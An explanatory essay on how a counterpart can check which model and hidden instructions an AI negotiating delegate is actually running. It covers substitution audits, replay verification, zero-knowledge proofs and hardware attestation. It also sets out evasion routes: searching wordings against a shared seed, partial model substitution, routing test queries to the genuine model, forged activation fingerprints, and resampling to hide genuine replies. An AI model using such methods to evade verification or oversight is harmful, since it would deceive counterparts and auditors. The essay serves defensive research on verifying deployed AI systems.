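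These conditions are hard to meet for two parties who don't share a computer. As *IsoMoE* (2026) explains, different hardware can round intermediate results differently. Changing the number of chips that share a model can also change its output, even without random sampling, though *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) offers a method that prevents this. Two large firms could agree on identical machines, which a person selling a house probably couldn't do, though they might be able to rent them.

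Worse, sharing the seed before a negotiation lets the seller search for a wording that makes the delegate give way. Suppose the delegate gives way to any particular wording 1% of the time, and that changing the wording amounts to a fresh draw. A seller who knows the seed can try 300 wordings on his own copy of the delegate. He has a 95% chance of finding at least one that gets $19,000 out of it, which he can then send to the real delegate. The arithmetic is the same as for 300 clean runs, but here it works against the buyer, who is safe only if the delegate never gives way.

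The two sides could avoid this by building the seed from two secret numbers, one fixed by each side before the talks and both revealed afterwards. Neither could then predict the delegate's draws, and both could check them later. But during the talks the seller would know only the odds, like the lender whose tests weren't worth running. Sharing the seed in advance suits cases like the loan, where the robot receives one fixed request and the lender only has to decide whether to trust it.

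Logs also can't show the seller in advance what the delegate will read later, and the buyer may not want him to see them even after the deal. An arbitrator could review them confidentially, but she would need some way of knowing that they were complete and came from the delegate that made the deal. She could then replay the negotiation with a single line changed and see whether the delegate would still have refused. A buyer who expects this has less reason to plant a secret concession. But the replay helps the seller only if he can wait for the result before selling or undo the sale afterwards.

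## Whether the delegate that was inspected is the one deployed

Suppose a seller examines the buyer's delegate on Monday, runs it ten thousand times and concludes that it won't pay more than $16,000. The messages he receives on Friday come from whatever system the buyer has connected to the conversation, and he can't tell from the text which one that is. If the buyer has switched to a delegate that will pay $19,000, the seller tested a program that isn't involved in the sale.

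The buyer has the same motive as the duopolist who secretly revised his order. With a human delegate, he could change his lawyer's instructions overnight, but he couldn't replace her with someone who looked identical, and the seller could check her identity by asking for a document or phoning her firm. With an AI delegate, he can change both the instructions and the delegate.

If the buyer rents a model, the company that runs it or a reseller can also switch the model, possibly without the buyer's knowledge. Most research on model substitution is about these companies, because customers who pay for an expensive model worry about getting a cheap one. A counterpart can use the methods from this research, although they weren't designed for him.

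### Changes that nobody announced

For *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Bruckner reports in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) that 11 of the 31 produced text statistically incompatible with the original weights.

The 11 companies weren't necessarily cheating. Some may have quantised the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory, and others may have made a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the company's models from choosing their most likely tokens, so they sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. In an evaluation of companies serving Kimi K2, some versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version in how they used tools. An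 honest mistake still matters to a counterpart, because a delegate that uses its tools differently may also bargain differently.

Other cases are harder to explain as mistakes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One offered GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, but its answers to maths and science questions differed measurably from those of both official models. Bruckner surveyed 165 models and couldn't distinguish the answers of one company's own-brand flagship from those of an open Qwen model.

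Instructions can change just as quietly. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and later began publishing them. People noticed the change because the replies were odd. An instruction to concede at $19,000 under pressure would be harder to notice, because it would affect only the few conversations where it applied.

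The cases closest to delegation involve supposedly autonomous agents. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, report that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Others allegedly manipulated their agents' outputs to advertise tokens or authorise salary payments.

Published documentation doesn't help a counterpart much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which catalogues 30 widely used agents, found that most developers share little information about safety and evaluations. Even complete documentation would describe only the product in general, not the instructions that the buyer wrote for his delegate.

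### Comparing the replies with a reference

Even without help, a counterpart can compare the delegate's text with text from the model it is supposed to be. Suppose he asks both the same yes-or-no question many times. The genuine model outputs "yes" 90% of the time, and the system at the buyer's address outputs it 60% of the time. Two replies from the genuine model then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), two from the buyer's system match 52% of the time, and one reply from each match 58% of the time. Adding the first two figures and subtracting twice the third gives 0.18. If both sets of replies came from the same model, the result would be 0, apart from chance variation.

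The test by Gao and her co-authors extends this to longer replies by counting the positions where two replies have the same token. To allow for chance, the auditor pools the two sets of replies, splits the pool at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a difference as large as the original one.

Tests that identify a model from its text work best when the models are quite different. In an earlier study, classifiers were about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, and about 80% accurate with larger and smaller models from the same series. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained the same kind of classifier to tell four models from their quantised copies, and it was right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much either, because a hidden instruction such as "You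 are LLaMA" usually changes the answer.

The result for quantised copies is less worrying for a seller than for a customer who has paid for the full version. If nobody can tell the copy's ordinary replies from the original's, the two probably bargain similarly most of the time. But ordinary chat shows little about how each version responds in rare situations, such as the seventh request for $17,000.

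Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could make detection harder by using the substitute model for only some requests, or by recognising likely test questions and sending those to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies for catching partial substitution. The auditor runs the claimed model on his own computer and calculates how unlikely each of the service's replies is under that model. An honest provider's settings shift this figure for the whole batch, so the auditor first adjusts for a general shift. He then counts the replies that still look very unlikely and flags the service if there are too many.

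Across 26 honest services, audits of 200 requests raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. The researchers then simulated providers that used another model for 10% of requests. In 13 of 16 settings, the audit caught them at least 69% of the time. The other three were all among the tests on the model Qwen3.8-27B:

| Model that answers 10% of the requests | Caught, short replies | Caught, long replies |
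|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Related model with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same series | 83% | 99% |
| Model from another developer (DeepSeek) | 100% | 100% |

Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies coming from the substitute, the audit caught only 7% of cases, so the 0% is not just due to too few requests. The audit still clearly improves on two older methods, which caught nothing in the main short-reply tests once the researchers made them tolerate the same range of honest settings. TokenRhythm tested its own method, so the figures need independent confirmation.

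### What outside comparisons miss in a negotiation

An audit like TokenRhythm's requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used on the many commercial models whose weights are secret. Bruckner's method needs only a trusted copy of the model that the auditor can query. It asks for things like a random number between 1 and 100, because models are bad at choosing randomly and each favours particular answers. With ten such questions in four languages, the method wrongly rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. With about 120 one-word replies, the error rate is 10.6%.

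The method takes few resources, but Bruckner sends his own fixed instructions with every question, which a seller talking to someone else's delegate can't do. If the delegate has been told to discuss only the house, it may decline to name a random animal.

Hidden instructions are a bigger problem than hidden weights. Mei and colleagues deliberately treat a provider's default instructions as legitimate, which makes sense for a customer checking whether he got the right model. But the same model can refuse to pay more than $16,000 under one set of instructions and pay $19,000 under another. One service adds its own instructions to every request, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time with short replies and 99% with long ones. So instructions can leave traces in the text, but a seller who found such traces couldn't tell a harmless request for politeness from a secret permission to pay more.

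These audits also judge a batch of replies as a whole, but a negotiation may depend on a single reply. A buyer who let the inspected delegate write 199 messages and wrote the last one himself would almost certainly pass the audit.

### Replaying the computation

Some checks need the provider's help only in advance. One, described in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show with an answer. An auditor gives each model a secret list of words, trains an add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries, and later counts them. But the provider could have the right model write the summary and a different one write the answer, which is the part the seller cares about.

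Karvonen and colleagues check the answer itself. A model's software can choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. A verifier who has the seed for those random numbers, the weights and the full input can recompute the totals. Suppose "decline" comes to 4.1 and "accept" to 2.1, but the delegate answered "accept". Rounding differences between computers could explain a gap of 0.01, but hardly a gap of 2.

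In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model from a heavily quantised copy almost perfectly. Small changes, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, were harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different chips. The method adds almost no work for the provider. The verifier can process a finished reply several times faster than the provider wrote it, so the seller could check each message before answering.

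If the buyer shares his instructions with the verifier, replay checks those too, because different instructions would have produced different scores. This is a major advantage over comparing text from outside. But the buyer would probably want an arbitrator to run the replay, so that the seller doesn't see the instructions.

A provider can also send a fingerprint of the model's activations along with the reply. The verifier runs the model on the same text and compares the fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues' version can detect heavy quantisation from only two tokens. However, they point out that a fingerprint proves only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. The buyer could type "I can't go above $16,000" himself, run the inspected model over the sentence and send a matching fingerprint.

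### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one side prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In principle, the buyer could prove that the delegate from Monday wrote Friday's message without showing the seller its weights or instructions.

Proving that a reply came from the inspected model is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that takes 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. A run produces one token, so a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days. Later systems are much faster, but they usually prove a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers. The real model can occasionally give a different answer from the simplified one, and then even an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave.

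*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way around both problems. The provider publishes a short code that commits it to the weights, the number formats, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens. It then runs the real model as usual and afterwards proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation were correct to within rounding error. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer in about a hundredth of a second.

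So far, Song has produced such proofs mainly for a small model with 0.6 billion weights, taking 450 seconds of computing on a graphics chip. Song has put a 4-billion-weight model through only a development run. For a 30-billion-weight model, Song has shown a more limited check in which the sampled weights are public. The mathematical argument that the faster version leaks no secrets is also unfinished. Song works independently, and all these figures are Song's own.

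For a negotiation, the proof's tolerance matters more than its speed. With the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song chose these settings to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and says that the guarantee doesn't cover small changes to the output. Changing "decline" to "accept" in a 40-token reply alters 2.5% of it. Even the strictest setting Song prices, which costs about 6.6 times as much, would allow that change.

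### How a chip vouches for its software

Attestation relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of a mathematical proof. A typical check has six steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the delegate starts, the chip loads its software into a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. It also computes a fingerprint of that software, which any change to the software would change.
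3. The seller sends a random number that he has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint, the random number and a new public key that the delegate's software has just created.
5. The seller checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the delegate he inspected on Monday. The random number shows him that the report is new.
6. The delegate signs its messages with its new key, so the seller knows they come from the software in the report.

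Without the last step, the buyer could run the inspected delegate on one machine, forward its report and let another system do the talking.

The method is fast enough for real use. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) built a system for this purpose, called Omega, on commercial AMD and NVIDIA chips, and report in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that it performs as well as an unprotected system. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) concludes that some of the hardware is mature enough for targeted uses, but that no widely established system yet protects a whole agent.

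Researchers have broken hardware protections of this kind. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from the threats Omega guards against. That exclusion is reasonable if the delegate runs in a large company's data centre, but less so if it runs on a machine in the buyer's office.

### Adding the instructions and the tools

A fingerprint of the software may not cover everything that shapes the delegate. If the program loads its instructions from a file after it starts, the buyer can edit the file without changing the fingerprint. Omega therefore combines fingerprints of the agent's program, the model, any add-ons to the model and the instructions into a single identity. A separate part of the system checks every tool use against written rules and keeps a log that nobody can alter undetected.

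Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, let the organisation that receives a request check what the sender's agent is running. The sender's organisation records the approved model, tools and a fingerprint of the instructions in the agent's credentials, and the receiver refuses any agent that doesn't match. They tested this in a simulation. Without their defences, the agents' own models sometimes refused to go along with an attack, but not reliably:

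| Attack | Stopped without the defences | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Changing the instructions | 27% | 100% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because comparing two genuine fingerprints is easy. In the simulation, the same program produced and checked the fingerprints, so nobody could submit a false one. The sender's own organisation also decides what counts as approved, so a buyer could approve a delegate that pays $19,000 and it would pass the check. The seller needs to compare the credentials with the fingerprint he recorded on Monday.

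A check can also come too early. Nguyen and Husain's simulation checks an agent once, when its request arrives, and doesn't check other agents that the request reaches later. In a week-long negotiation, a check at the start isn't enough. The seller should ask for a new report just before signing, or deal only with software that can't accept new instructions without changing its fingerprint.

Even then, the buyer could send his delegate an ordinary message on Thursday saying that $19,000 would be fine. Forough and colleagues note that outside tools and storage lie wholly or partly outside the protected area, so a new mandate could also arrive in a document the delegate looks up. To rule this out, the inspected software would have to reject private messages from its principal, which most buyers would find hard to accept.

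### Who has to cooperate

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) reviewed 120 studies of security in commercial AI services and found that customers acting alone can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. A counterpart is in an even weaker position because he isn't a customer, so he needs the principal's agreement and often the provider's as well.

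The sceptics' claim that outsiders can't confirm which system is running is therefore roughly right when the counterpart gets no help. With enough text, he can often detect a very different model, but he learns almost nothing about its instructions. The claim is wrong when the principal and provider both help, because attestation can already tie a message to a particular model and set of instructions, provided the counterpart trusts the chip.

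A delegation dispute may also be easier to settle than the one most of this research addresses. Song rejects receipts signed by the provider because the provider is the party under suspicion. In the house sale, the main suspect is the buyer, and the company that runs his model usually has no interest in the price. If that company signed a statement of which model and instructions produced each reply, the seller would have good reason to believe it.

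Grigor and colleagues achieve something similar without requiring the company to change anything. In their system, a third party certifies a record of the encrypted exchange between the buyer's agent and the model's provider, and the buyer can hide parts of the record. A certified request typically takes less than three times as long as an ordinary one. The seller still has to trust the provider to serve the model it names.

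The buyer can also suppress genuine replies. Suppose the inspected delegate accepts a fair offer 90% of the time. If the buyer runs it 20 times on the same offer, he has an 88% chance of getting at least one refusal, which he can send with a valid certificate. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent this. Fixing the seed for each message in advance would prevent it, because only one reply would then pass a replay.

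An honest buyer benefits from attestation if it convinces the seller, so once such checks are cheap and common, refusing one will look suspicious. In Koçkesen and Ok's model, the proposer draws the same kind of inference when someone hires a delegate. For now, a buyer who refuses has probably just never heard of attestation.

A human lawyer can prove who she is without any of this technology, but she can't prove what her client told her this morning. Attested instructions and a complete log could prove what an AI delegate was told.

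### Weapons that may or may not have a human in charge

Cooperation is hardest to get from an enemy. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued in his work on autonomous weapons that an adversary can't see whether software is controlling a weapon. A drone can look the same from outside whether a remote pilot or a program is flying it. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk in which he asks how faster weapons with less human control could affect arms races and deterrence.

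The lack of visibility makes both threats and reassurances harder to believe. A machine that retaliates automatically does not deter a rival who doubts that it exists, and a state that keeps humans in control finds it just as hard to prove that it does.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows how long such uncertainty can last. According to Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), most accounts suggest that if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send the order to strike. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

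Governments currently rely on promises. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and Britain and France have made similar commitments. Horowitz recommends dialogue, shared norms and an agreement to share information about incidents involving autonomous systems. These measures can reduce misunderstandings, but they don't let either side check the other's software.

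Attestation could in theory fill that gap, but each state would have to trust the chips in the other's weapons and let the other inspect its software, which might reveal how to defeat it. The check would also have to work during a crisis, when a state has the strongest reasons to load different software.

Human control was never fully visible either, since no enemy could read a pilot's orders. But an enemy could at least assume that a person would make the final decision. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Without inspection, an enemy can't tell whether a person still makes that judgment.
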